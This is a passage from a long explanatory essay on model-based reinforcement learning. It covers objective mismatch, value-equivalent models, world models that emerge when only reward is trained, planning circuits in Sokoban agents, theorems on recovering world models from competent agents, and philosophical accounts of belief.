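The value of the most frequent outcome may also be far from the average value. Suppose an action leads to the states worth 0 and 10 with probability 0.45 each, and to the state worth 5 with probability 0.1. The average value is 5. A crude model has to give one outcome a probability of 0.98 and each of the others 0.01. If it is fitted by maximum likelihood, the 0.98 will go to the state worth 0 or the state worth 10, so the model's average will be 0.15 or 9.85. A model that gives 0.98 to the rarest outcome, the state worth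 5, has an average of exactly 5. Grimm and colleagues proved in 2020 that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model in this way even when one is available. In their experiments on three small tasks, models fitted to value outperformed models fitted by maximum likelihood, and the margin was widest when capacity was most restricted.

### Accurate models and successful agents

Lambert and colleagues coined the term "objective mismatch" for the difference between the model's training objective, accuracy, and the agent's objective, reward. They trained 1,000 models of the cart and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models that predicted better on data from expert behaviour tended to lead to more reward, but there was no clear relationship between accuracy and reward on data that covered the whole range of possible situations.

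They also searched for an accurate model that would do badly. They started with a cart model and adjusted only its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters. Planning with the original model earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. After the adjustment, the reward fell to 98, while the model's accuracy on its test data improved slightly. This shows that an accurate model can be bad for planning, although ordinary training would rarely produce one this bad because it doesn't search for them.

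The mismatch arises because agents usually plan with an imperfect model as if it were true, and their search for high reward then exploits the model's errors. A perfectly accurate model would avoid this problem. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) points out that a Bayesian agent that planned with its full uncertainty about the transitions would avoid it too, because the observed transitions contain all the information it needs.

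Lambert and colleagues' remedy was to give more weight to data near an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Weighting data by reward would be easier, but they warn that the model might then describe the route to the goal poorly, even if it describes the goal well.

Wei and colleagues found 46 papers that proposed solutions and divided them into four families. Methods in the first family reweight the training data, for example towards what the current policy does. Those in the second derive the training of both the model and the policy from a single inference problem. The third family consists of value-equivalent methods. In the fourth, the planner is a differentiable program, and the designer adjusts the model to improve the results of planning, which in some versions means raising the agent's reward.

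Some of these methods do produce wishful models. Wei and colleagues describe one by Chow and colleagues (2020), in which the ideal model is

p̃(s′ | s, a) ∝ p(s′ | s, a) · exp( V(s′) )

This is the exponential rule that turned a reassuring answer into a confident one when users rewarded it. If an action leads with equal chance to states worth 0 and 1, the model gives the better state a probability of 0.73. The method partly compensates by penalising the planner for the gap between the model and the truth, which lowers the estimated value from 0.73 to 0.62, still above the true average of 0.5. A later method corrected the overestimate in the overall objective. Its model still leaned towards good outcomes, and this seemed to speed up learning, perhaps because an optimistic agent tries more things. Methods for agents that learn from a fixed set of data, and so can't test optimistic predictions,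 may instead train the model to be pessimistic wherever data are missing.

### What the economy costs

The case for fitting a model to value is strongest when the environment contains a lot of irrelevant detail and the model is too small to represent it all. According to Wei and colleagues, one refined value-based method outperformed maximum likelihood when the researchers shrank the network or added distracting inputs, but the two methods reached similar solutions when the network was large enough. Another method, which fits the model to policy gradients, handled irrelevant inputs better in a simple control problem but showed no advantage on harder simulated robots. An agent with a large network in a simple environment may therefore gain little from ignoring irrelevant detail.

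The disadvantage of these models appears when the goal changes. The cart's model failed far from the centre because it lacked data, so driving the cart there would have fixed it. A value-equivalent model can fail even in places the agent has visited many times, because its training didn't require it to separate outcomes with the same average value. Its hidden state may also have discarded whatever a new reward depends on, so the designer can't simply give it a new reward function.

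Training on more goals reduces this risk. Each new goal adds value functions that the model has to match, just as varied tasks led simulated organisms to evolve perception that preserved the order of the world. Designers can also require the model to predict more than reward and value. Wei and colleagues report on an agent, TD-MPC, that also learns to predict its own encoding of the next observation. It outperformed the previous leading agents on a set of 104 control tasks. After training on 80 tasks together and some further training on new ones, it did almost twice as well on the new tasks as an agent that started from scratch.

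## World models that arise when only reward is trained

Even MuZero's model has to predict reward and value, so training corrects it when those predictions are wrong. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) ran a harder test by dropping that requirement and adjusting the model only to raise the agent's score. They were motivated by evolution, since brains contain useful models of the world even though natural selection acted on survival, not directly on the accuracy of an animal's forecasts.

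### How wrong a useful model can be

Before the experiments, the researchers make a preliminary point about balancing a pole on a moving cart. If the pole leans by a small angle φ and is turning at a rate ω, gravity makes it fall faster in proportion to φ, and a simple controller responds with a push that depends on φ and ω. In suitable units,

angular acceleration = k · φ + u₁ · φ + u₂ · ω

where k is the strength of gravity's effect and u₁ and u₂ are the controller's settings. The pole settles upright whenever u₁ is below −k and u₂ is below 0.

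Suppose the true k is 10, but a designer works from a model in which gravity is three times as strong, so k is 30. Settings of u₁ = −40 and u₂ = −5 balance the pole in the model, and they also balance the real pole because −40 is well below −10. If the model instead underestimates k, at 2, a setting of u₁ = −5 looks safe, but the real pole falls over.

Freeman and colleagues go much further by drawing all four coefficients of the model at random. They find controller settings that stabilise this imaginary system, then apply them to the real one. Random search finds a working controller this way with high probability, even though the model's forecasts are useless and its values for the pole's length and the cart's mass are wrong. The researchers note that most tasks are far less forgiving, but the example shows that an agent's success in using a model doesn't imply that the model is accurate.

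### Covering the agent's eyes

The main experiments use a method called observational dropout. At each step the agent sees the real environment only with probability p, the "peek probability". Otherwise it sees the output of an internal network M:

o_t = the real observation, with probability p
o_t = M(o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), with probability 1 − p

M receives the agent's previous observation, whether real or generated, and its last action. The policy acts on o_t, with no indication of whether it is real or generated. Each real observation resets M, so M's errors accumulate only between real observations.

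No part of the training compares M's output with what the agent would have seen. A version of REINFORCE adjusts M and the policy together, sampling whole sets of network weights instead of single actions. In the main task, each generation had 384 variants that made 16 attempts each, and the algorithm moved the weights towards the variants that scored best. Training took about 61 million attempts over 10,000 generations, which suggests that a score alone gives little direction.

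Reward is the objective for M, as it was for Ned's eyesight. But unlike Ned's fright, this reward depends on the real cart and pole, regardless of what M predicts. M can therefore raise the reward only by leading the policy to better actions, not by predicting a pleasant scene that isn't real.

That still doesn't require M to be accurate. If a policy pushes only two thirds as hard as it should, an M that exaggerates every lean by half will get more reward than an accurate one. The policy's occasional real observations limit such compensating errors, because a policy that had adapted to exaggerated angles would misjudge the real ones. This check weakens as real observations become rarer.

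### What the blindfolded agent learned

The task was harder than balancing because the pole started hanging down. The agent had to add energy to swing it up, then remove energy to hold it there. The agent could still do this at p = 10 per cent, when there is a 12 per cent chance that the next 20 frames will all be invented. At p = 5 per cent it succeeded about half the time.

The agent might have managed this even if M wasn't much like the real cart and pole, so the researchers tested M by training new policies entirely inside it and then moving them to the real task. Some of these policies swung the real pole up and balanced it briefly. The models that worked best came from agents trained with peek probabilities of about 3 to 5 per cent, although those agents didn't fully solve the task themselves. No useful model emerged when p was high. An agent that sees 90 per cent of frames has only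 a 1 per cent chance of missing the next two, so the accuracy of M barely affects its reward, and training on reward does little to improve M.

The models were consistently inaccurate near the upright position. In one of them, the pole came to rest at a slant, and a policy trained in that model could swing the real pole up but soon let it fall. Freeman and colleagues explain that an occasional real observation is enough to keep a nearly upright pole balanced, so modeling that position accurately did not increase the reward. The agent did need M to swing the pole up, so M learned how the pole moves during that phase.

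The paper also compares M, the reward-trained model, with a model trained to predict the next observation, using data from a model-free agent as it learned the task. Policies trained inside M did better on the real task than policies trained inside a predictor described as the same size (120 units), but the advantage disappeared when the predictor was ten times wider. This fits the earlier finding that a small model does better when it uses its capacity for whatever affects value. The exact comparison is uncertain, however, because the paper's appendix gives M only 30 hidden units.

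### Apples, fires and a racetrack

A second experiment shows how much the network's design matters. An agent moved around a 12 × 12 grid containing 30 apples and 30 fires, and saw only a 5 × 5 patch at a time. Each apple gave a reward, and each fire gave a larger penalty. Predicting the next view mostly means shifting the current one. If the agent steps right, everything it sees moves one square left and a new column appears.

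The researchers tried two designs for M: a fully connected network with 10,650 parameters, which could in principle learn any such shift, and a convolutional network with 1,201 parameters, which applies one small rule to every square and its four neighbours. The smaller network reliably led to higher scores, because a rule that works the same way everywhere is close to what a shift requires, and random search is more likely to find it. But some of these smaller models failed to predict that an apple disappears when the agent eats it, because they couldn't treat the agent's position differently from any other.

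A typical convolutional model reliably predicted the results of steps down and to the right but not up or to the left, and those two directions were enough for the task. Nobody could match the outputs of the fully connected models to the next view in any direction, yet the agents that used them scored almost as well. These outputs apparently encoded information in a form the policies had learned to use, like the hidden state of a network with memory. So two agents trained on the same rewards can earn similar scores even when only one contains a recognisable world model.

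In a third experiment, a simulated racing car stayed on the track with 70 per cent of the frames missing. M predicted small shifts in the car's position and some of the bends ahead. After a long blind stretch, it also predicted a bend that wasn't there, until a real frame corrected it. This experiment is weaker evidence for what reward can do alone, because M worked on a 16-number summary of each image, produced by a network trained separately to reconstruct images.

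### Plans in a Sokoban player

Observational dropout forces the agent to learn a model by giving it a component that can only do its job by acting as one. Finding something like a model in an agent designed without such a component is more surprising. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for one in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push may make the level impossible to solve.

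The agent, called DRC, is model-free because it does not output a prediction of the next board. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, passing information between neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues trained it for 250 million steps. Researchers already knew that DRC agents solve more levels when given extra time before moving. This suggested planning, but elaborate rules of thumb could also have explained it.

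The researchers asked two questions about each square: from which direction will the agent next step onto it, and in which direction will the agent next push a box off it? Each answer is one of four directions or "never". The researchers then trained linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum for each possible answer, to read the answers from the 32 numbers at that square. Each probe has only 160 weights, 32 for each of the five answers, so it can do little computation of its own.

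A probe might still succeed by working out the likely move from the board's layout, so the researchers gave other probes the board itself. These did far worse, so the answers were already present in the network in a simple form. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the answers became more accurate with each round of computation. In examples that the researchers picked out, the network first marked an obvious route for a box, then switched to a longer one because the first was blocked.

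A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the agent's choice of route. They built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box, where the agent normally chose the short one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

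| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns varied greatly in effect. Some worked often, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. The contrast is still clear, especially in the last layer.

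Timing gives some further support. The researchers saved a copy of the agent every million training steps for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans the probes could read well also solved more levels after standing still for five steps.

These results are stronger evidence that the network has a plan than that it has a belief about the world. When a probe decodes that a box will go left, it may be detecting a forecast or a decision, and the agent's own behaviour will make either come true. The interventions point to a decision, because altering the numbers the probe reads changed where the box went, whereas altering a weather forecast wouldn't change the weather. But to choose a route that works, the network must also encode something about what a push does, and the probes don't locate that information.

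### How the plan gets made

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found part of it by examining the weights of another DRC agent, trained on images of 10 × 10 boards. They identified 59 of its 96 channels (32 in each layer) as carrying the plan. A high number in a "right" channel at some square means that a box or the agent at that square will move right. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels caused a drop of 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for a random 37 of the plan channels.

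The network builds a route in stages.

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Small sets of weights, which the researchers call plan-extension kernels, lengthen each marked path by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Other kernels let a path turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative numbers. The kernels carry these back along the path, which erases a route that leads nowhere.
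4. If two routes for a box compete, the more strongly marked one suppresses the other.

The kernels in the second stage encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the negative numbers encode that a wall prevents this. These are facts about the world, since they hold whether or not the agent decides to push. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe the kernels as components of a transition model. The knowledge is fairly general, since the agent solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied the kernels by 1.4. However, nothing they describe predicts the complete next board, so this is a partial world model that serves one search procedure.

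The results also give reason for caution about probes. Attempts to change the agent's next action succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time through the box channels and 82.5 per cent through a probe for box movement. For the agent's own movement, they succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time through the channels and 20.7 per cent through a probe. The researchers conclude that probes give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan as well as to those that carry it.

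The plan channels don't simply copy the reward. The network doesn't mark long routes more weakly, even though every step in Sokoban carries a penalty of 0.1. The agent tends to take short routes because the kernels extend paths at a limited speed, so the shorter path usually connects first. By exploiting this, the researchers got the agent to take the longer of two paths. Someone who saw only the agent's behaviour would probably have concluded that it estimated the penalty for each route.

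The effect of reward is harder to isolate in Sokoban than in the blindfolded cart. The DRC network also contains a critic, so some of the knowledge in the kernels may come from using reward as evidence. The architecture also helps, since a network with a cell for every square and the same weights everywhere can easily learn a rule like "one square to the right". Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, but all had this architecture. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different network on Sokoban and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

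### Would a perfect player forget the board?

In Sokoban, knowing how boxes move helps on every level, but researchers disagree about what happens to knowledge that doesn't affect reward. Some expect a fully trained agent to end up without it. If a version of Othello had a button that won the game on the first move, the best policy would be to press it, and an agent that had converged on this policy wouldn't need to know anything else about the game. Chess endgame tables are a real example of perfect play without understanding. They list the best move for every position with a few pieces left, but contain none of the reasoning that produced them. Value equivalence also supports this view, since it lets a model omit whatever never changes a value.

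The reply is that real training stops well short of this limit, because training to convergence wastes computing power. Even at the limit, many different networks can carry out the same best policy, some by tracking the board and others by using rules of thumb. On this view, it is more useful to ask what a learning rule tends to produce from a given starting network.

The two sides partly agree. Those who expect knowledge to vanish accept that a large language model installed in a robot would probably keep most of what it knew, because it has capacity to spare. They worry more about a small, fast controller trained to imitate the large model. The controller might act just as well while lacking much of the large model's world model, which would leave less to inspect for safety.

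As with the walker's reading, a policy-gradient rule on average neither strengthens nor weakens an unused memory of the board. Noise may wear the memory away, and training will remove it if it takes up capacity that something useful needs or if the rule also shrinks the network's weights, as MuZero's does. Otherwise it can persist for a long time. But reward gives an agent that starts from nothing no reason to acquire such knowledge. The grid-world model that predicted only two directions, for example, had probably never learned the others.

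Experiments with Othello provide some weak evidence. A network trained to predict random legal moves learned to represent the state of the board, which it was never shown. A second network, trained on good moves, seemed to represent the board much less well. But the second network also learned by predicting recorded moves and never received a reward, so it can't show what training on reward removes from a world model.

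A designer who wants the network to keep representing the board can also train it to reconstruct the board, but then the score is no longer the only training signal. Another proposal is to train a network on legal moves first, freeze it, and then train new layers on top to play well. The frozen layers would still represent the board, but the new layers could learn not to use that representation.

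## Recovering a world model from a policy or its values

Researchers had to look inside the Sokoban-playing network to find out what it had learned about boxes and walls. For some agents this is unnecessary, because we can work out how the environment behaves from their choices or their value estimates.

Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem is much weaker than the title of their paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. The theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpreted any such policy as a model, which includes policies that choose the same action in every state. By this definition, a pump that keeps a cellar dry by running constantly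 is a model of the cellar, even though it would run the same way if it never rained.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a chair whenever it needs to has little use for a stored map of the furniture. Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour can emerge from a continual loop of perception and action without any internal representation.

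### A theorem about competent agents

Richens and colleagues assume an agent that is competent at many different goals. The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning it receives a goal as input and acts to achieve it. The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may require several of these in order, and the length of the sequence is the goal's depth. The agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

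The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The next state depends only on the present state and action, and the transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions.
- The agent's policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action.
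- For every composite goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have.

The number δ is a failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent learned or what is inside it.

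Under these assumptions, the agent's policy fully determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at n = 11 and 0.07 at n = 101. The error bound can be just as low for a less reliable agent if it can handle longer goals. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but the error is still at most 0.07 at n = 901.

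The limit is less useful for rare events. If P = 0.01, it is 0.015 at n = 101 with δ = 0.1, which is more than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very competent even though we can't tell from its policy whether a one-in-a-hundred accident is possible. The limit is zero for outcomes that are certain or impossible, because an agent with δ below 1 never chooses an option that cannot succeed when the alternative can.

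### Measuring a probability with either-or goals

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets on the same event. Suppose that crossing a bridge ends in the village with probability 0.8 and in the river otherwise. The agent can achieve its goal in either of two ways. It can raise its left hand, then cross the bridge five times and reach the village at most k times. Or it can raise its right hand, then cross five times and reach the village more than k times.

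The agent commits itself by raising a hand. It must then keep returning to the bridge, which it can always do, but it cannot influence how each crossing ends. Its best chance of success is therefore the chance of getting the required number of villages in five independent attempts.

| k | Left hand: at most k villages | Right hand: more than k villages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
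| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A perfect agent raises its right hand for k = 3 and its left for k = 4. It switches at four villages in five crossings, so the estimate is 4/5, or 0.8. The estimate matches the true value by luck, since any probability between about 0.69 and 0.87 would produce the same switch. With 50 crossings the agent switches at 40, and the range narrows to 0.79–0.81. Each crossing adds two to the depth of the goal and the raised hand adds one, so five crossings correspond to n = 11 and 50 to n = 101.

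An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. With δ = 0.1, it can choose the worse hand only if that hand has at least a 47 per cent chance of success. The worse options in the table all have much lower chances, so this agent would make the same choices as a perfect one.

Brooks's robot could manage without a model because it could look before it acted. The agent in the proof has to raise a hand before making any of the crossings that decide the bet, so it can't first observe what happens at the bridge.

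Goals that end after one step reveal far less. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that even optimal choices of action for such goals place no limit on any single transition probability. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal for every next-step goal, whatever the probabilities were, so any record of choices is compatible with any value from 0 to 1. The choices do still allow comparisons between actions. If an optimal agent has to be in the village at the next step and takes the bridge instead of the ferry, the bridge must be at least as likely to get it there, but that probability could be 0.9 or 0.01.

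### Reading a model back out of an agent

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience collected by acting at random, with ten agents for each amount. They then gave each agent either-or goals of increasing depth and estimated the transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

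| Steps of experience | Average error, depth 10 | Average error, depth 50 | Average error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The estimates still improved as the agents gained experience and could handle deeper goals.

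An average error of 0.031 is hard to judge without knowing which transitions it covers. If it covers all 20 possible next states, as the paper's definition implies, estimating zero for every transition would give an average error of 0.05. If it covers only the transitions that can occur, at most five for each state and action, the same estimate would give an average error of at least 0.2.

The agents were also model-based, although the extraction method used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent without an explicit model would acquire one.

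This also explains why deeper goals helped the agents with 500 steps of experience so little. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent's choices are nearly optimal by its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether it is right or wrong. These agents had poor models, so even if the procedure recovered them accurately, the result would describe the environment poorly.

Older theorems, such as Savage's, also show how to infer a person's beliefs from their choices, but they need strong assumptions about rationality and don't connect the beliefs to the real environment. One could fit a set of beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random. Assuming that the agent is competent connects the recovered model to the real environment, because no agent could succeed at all those goals by consistently following a false model.

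### Random policies and hidden states

A deterministic agent has to pick one hand. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that may choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The condition is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two hands always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices contain no information about the bridge.

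However, the limit on the error is looser than for a deterministic agent. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.12 rather than 0.07 at depth 101. At depth 11 it is 0.59, which is useless because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5.

Cifuentes also removes the assumption that the agent can see its state. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same and the agent never knows where it is, because the goals require knowledge only for choosing which hand to raise. After that, the agent can wander at random and will eventually cross the bridge the required number of times. It may not find out that it has achieved the goal.

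That trick works because the goals refer to the true states and nothing penalises delay. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if delay were penalised. The extension is therefore mathematically sound, but we can conclude little from it about a robot with a poor camera, which presumably also has to finish its tasks promptly.

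A more practical improvement is to simplify the goals. An either-or goal with 50 crossings covers every possible order of villages and rivers, about a million billion sequences. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough. For example, the agent might choose between one crossing that ends in the river and seven in a row that don't. If the probability of the river is 0.2, the single crossing succeeds with probability 0.20 and the run of seven with probability 0.21, so a perfect agent chooses the seven. If the run has to be eight, its probability falls to 0.17 and the agent switches to the single crossing. Those two choices place the probability of the river between 0.19 and 0.20.

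For deterministic agents, the error with these goals shrinks roughly as log n / n, faster than the 1/√n rate in the original limit. The proof again requires δ below one half, though Cifuentes expects a longer argument could remove this condition.

### Solving the Bellman equation for the world

An agent's Q-values contain more information than its choices because they show how much better one action is than another. Letcher and colleagues use them to recover a model by inverting the Bellman equation. Their method, P-learning, holds the Q-values fixed and adjusts the transition probabilities until they satisfy the equation, whereas Q-learning, a standard model-free method, adjusts the Q-values for a given environment.

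For a goal g, let M_g(s′) be the reward for arriving in state s′ plus the discounted value of being there:

M_g(s′) = r_g(s′) + γ V_g(s′)

The Bellman equation then becomes

Q_g(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · M_g(s′)

Someone who knows the rewards, the agent's Q-values and its policy can calculate everything here except the transition probabilities. Each goal adds another linear equation for the same probabilities, because the bridge behaves the same way whatever the agent's goal is.

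Suppose crossing the bridge leads to the village with probability p and to the river with probability 1 − p. One of the agent's goals is to get off the mountain, for which either place will do, so M is 1 for both. The equation is

1 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1

which is true for every p. Another goal is to deliver a parcel, and for this M is 1 in the village and 0.25 in the river, where the parcel gets wet. If the Q-value of crossing is 0.85, then

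0.85 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.25

and p must be 0.8. The parcel would have been enough by itself. With two possible outcomes, a single goal leaves the probability free only if it values both outcomes equally.

The smaller the difference between the two values, the more an error in the Q-value changes the estimate of p. If the agent has learned 0.80 instead of 0.85, the estimate drops from 0.8 to 0.73. If a wet parcel were worth 0.95, the correct Q-value would be 0.99, and underestimating it by the same amount would give an estimate of −0.2, which isn't a valid probability.

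With many states, P-learning starts from a guess and improves it in steps. In a small table, the update for each state and action is

P ← P + α Mᵀ (Q − M P)

where M has a row for each goal and a column for each state, and Mᵀ is M with rows and columns exchanged. Letcher and colleagues prove that this converges if the step size α is small enough. Wherever the goals leave the probabilities free, however, the result depends on the initial guess. With only the goal of getting off the mountain, a guess of p = 0.5 would stay at 0.5, and an unwary researcher might take that number for something the agent had learned. The simple update can also produce negative probabilities, as in the parcel example, but a projection step or a suitable neural network keeps them valid.

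### How many goals are enough

Adding goals narrows down the possible models, much as it shrank the set of value-equivalent models. Letcher and colleagues prove that the following numbers of goals are sufficient for almost every choice of reward functions, provided the environment has finitely many states and the Q-values are exact.

| Environment | Goals that suffice |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 |
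| At most N possible next states after each action, and we know which | N − 1 |
| At most N possible next states, and we don't know which | 2N − 1 |
| No restriction on chance | As many as there are states |

A deterministic environment needs so few because each action has only one outcome to find. If the Q-value of an action is 0.72, the next state must be the one where M is 0.72. This fails when two states tie by having the same M. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, all squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so the Q-values can't show which of them a step leads to. Adding a little random noise to the rewards almost certainly breaks the ties. Errors in the Q-values do no harm in a deterministic environment as long as they are smaller than the gaps between the states' values.

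Recovering a world model is harder when outcomes are random, because different probability distributions over outcomes can have the same average value. In an environment with 100 states and no restriction on which states can follow which, recovery may require 100 goals with independent reward functions, whereas it requires only four for a robot that can only move to one of five known squares.

Letcher and colleagues describe environments with four or more states in which no single reward function is enough to identify the transition probabilities, even with Q-values for every possible policy and every discount factor.

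When states vary continuously, like the angle of a joint, whether the goals cover the space usually matters more than how many there are. If chance is also involved, the proofs apply only to agents whose policy stays the same for every goal.

### Models hidden in value learners

Letcher and colleagues experimented on model-free agents, whereas the earlier test used model-based ones. In FourRooms, a small grid world, one goal was enough to recover the world model almost perfectly when moves were deterministic. It took four goals in a windy version, where chance could affect each move only locally, and 20 in a fully random version with teleportation.

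Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip to a target. The agent trained on only four targets, one in each compass direction, and got a reward when the fingertip came close enough. The theorems require targets throughout the space, so they don't cover this case. The agent's Q-values were also inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model that P-learning extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012.

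That contrast is surprising. The method compares Q-values with one another rather than with their true values, so if an agent overvalues two neighbouring positions by similar amounts, much of the error may cancel out. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies did almost as well as the best possible ones on three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far out as any in training, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular speed of rotation. The speed result is the most striking because no reward in training had depended on speed. The Q-values did depend on speed, since it affects where the arm will be next, and this seems to have been enough for the model to include it.

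Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward almost always contained more accurate models. The rank correlation between an agent's reward and its model's error was −0.98. The correlation doesn't show that better models caused the better performance, since a larger network could have improved both.

In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four target positions and another on four target speeds. The world models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They take this as a sign that agents with very different aims can encode similar models. It also shows that agreement between two such models is weak evidence that either is right, since something, perhaps the network design or the extraction method, caused nearly the same errors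 in both.

### The reach of these results

These theorems assume agents with wide-ranging abilities or well-documented rewards. Letcher and colleagues calculate that the proof by Richens and colleagues requires competence at n · |S|² · |A| goals. With 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of n = 101, that is 202,000 goals, most of them as odd as reaching a village at most 37 times in 50 attempts. A walker trained with REINFORCE to avoid one dangerous path has only one goal, so neither theorem guarantees that anyone could recover a model from its policy. The Sokoban agents also had a single task, and the partial model found inside them is a finding about those networks that the theorems don't predict.

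P-learning needs fewer goals, but it also needs the rewards. If a researcher wrongly assumes that a wet parcel is worth 0.5 instead of 0.25, the same Q-value of 0.85 gives p = 0.7 instead of 0.8. The agent then seems to have a lower opinion of the bridge, although the error is in the reward the researcher assumed. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. P-learning derives a model from a policy and a goal, and like the other two it goes wrong if either input is wrong. It also can't be applied to agents that learn no Q-values, and it was not tested on very large finite environments in the work that introduced it.

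An agent that fails at the goals may still know how the bridge behaves but plan badly, in which case probes of its network might find knowledge that its choices don't reveal. Reliable success at long goals, however, requires the agent to have learned the environment's transition probabilities, so no agent can achieve it in an environment where those are too complicated to learn. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that designers may as well build explicit models. The first conclusion is true only if "model-free" means lacking information about the transitions, because an agent can acquire that information through model-free training, as the one in Reacher did.

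The policy may also contain this information without the agent using it. A printed list of the best hand to raise for every either-or goal, like a chess endgame table, would make no predictions, yet anyone could calculate the 0.8 from it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense. Someone who shares Brooks's view could therefore accept the theorem and still deny that a competent agent consults a representation of the world.

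## Whether states shaped by reward are beliefs

In 1927 the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that a chicken could, in one sense, believe that a kind of caterpillar is poisonous just by avoiding such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. This chicken has learned entirely from reward. Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and the answer determines whether the chicken has a belief about the caterpillars or has merely stopped eating them.

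### Four accounts of belief

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if both say "butter" and the man buys margarine, the man's mistake is in his shopping and the detective's is in his list. Later philosophers used this difference, called direction of fit, to distinguish beliefs from desires. On their account, a belief is a stored representation that ought to change when it doesn't match the world.

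A value learner's estimate resembles the detective's list, because each correction moves it towards the reward received. But it records reward rather than poison. A reading trained by REINFORCE is harder to classify, because training can leave a false reading uncorrected, as with Ned's blindness to spiders that rarely bite.

Ramsey's own account needs no stored representation. The chicken's avoidance counts as a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous because avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte's *Success Semantics* (1990) develops this idea. It holds that a belief is true under whatever conditions guarantee that the actions it causes will satisfy the agent's desires, so we have to know what an agent wants before we can say what it believes.

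Daniel Dennett holds that a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with that belief and suitable desires. If the chicken only declines to peck at stripes, a reflex explains this as well as a belief does. But if it also refuses feed with caterpillars mashed into it and chases its chicks away from caterpillars, a belief that caterpillars are poisonous explains all three behaviours.

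The weakest account equates belief with information that someone could recover from the policy, as in the theorems about competent agents and their Q-values. Tree rings contain information about past rainfall in this sense, but few people would say a tree has beliefs about the weather.

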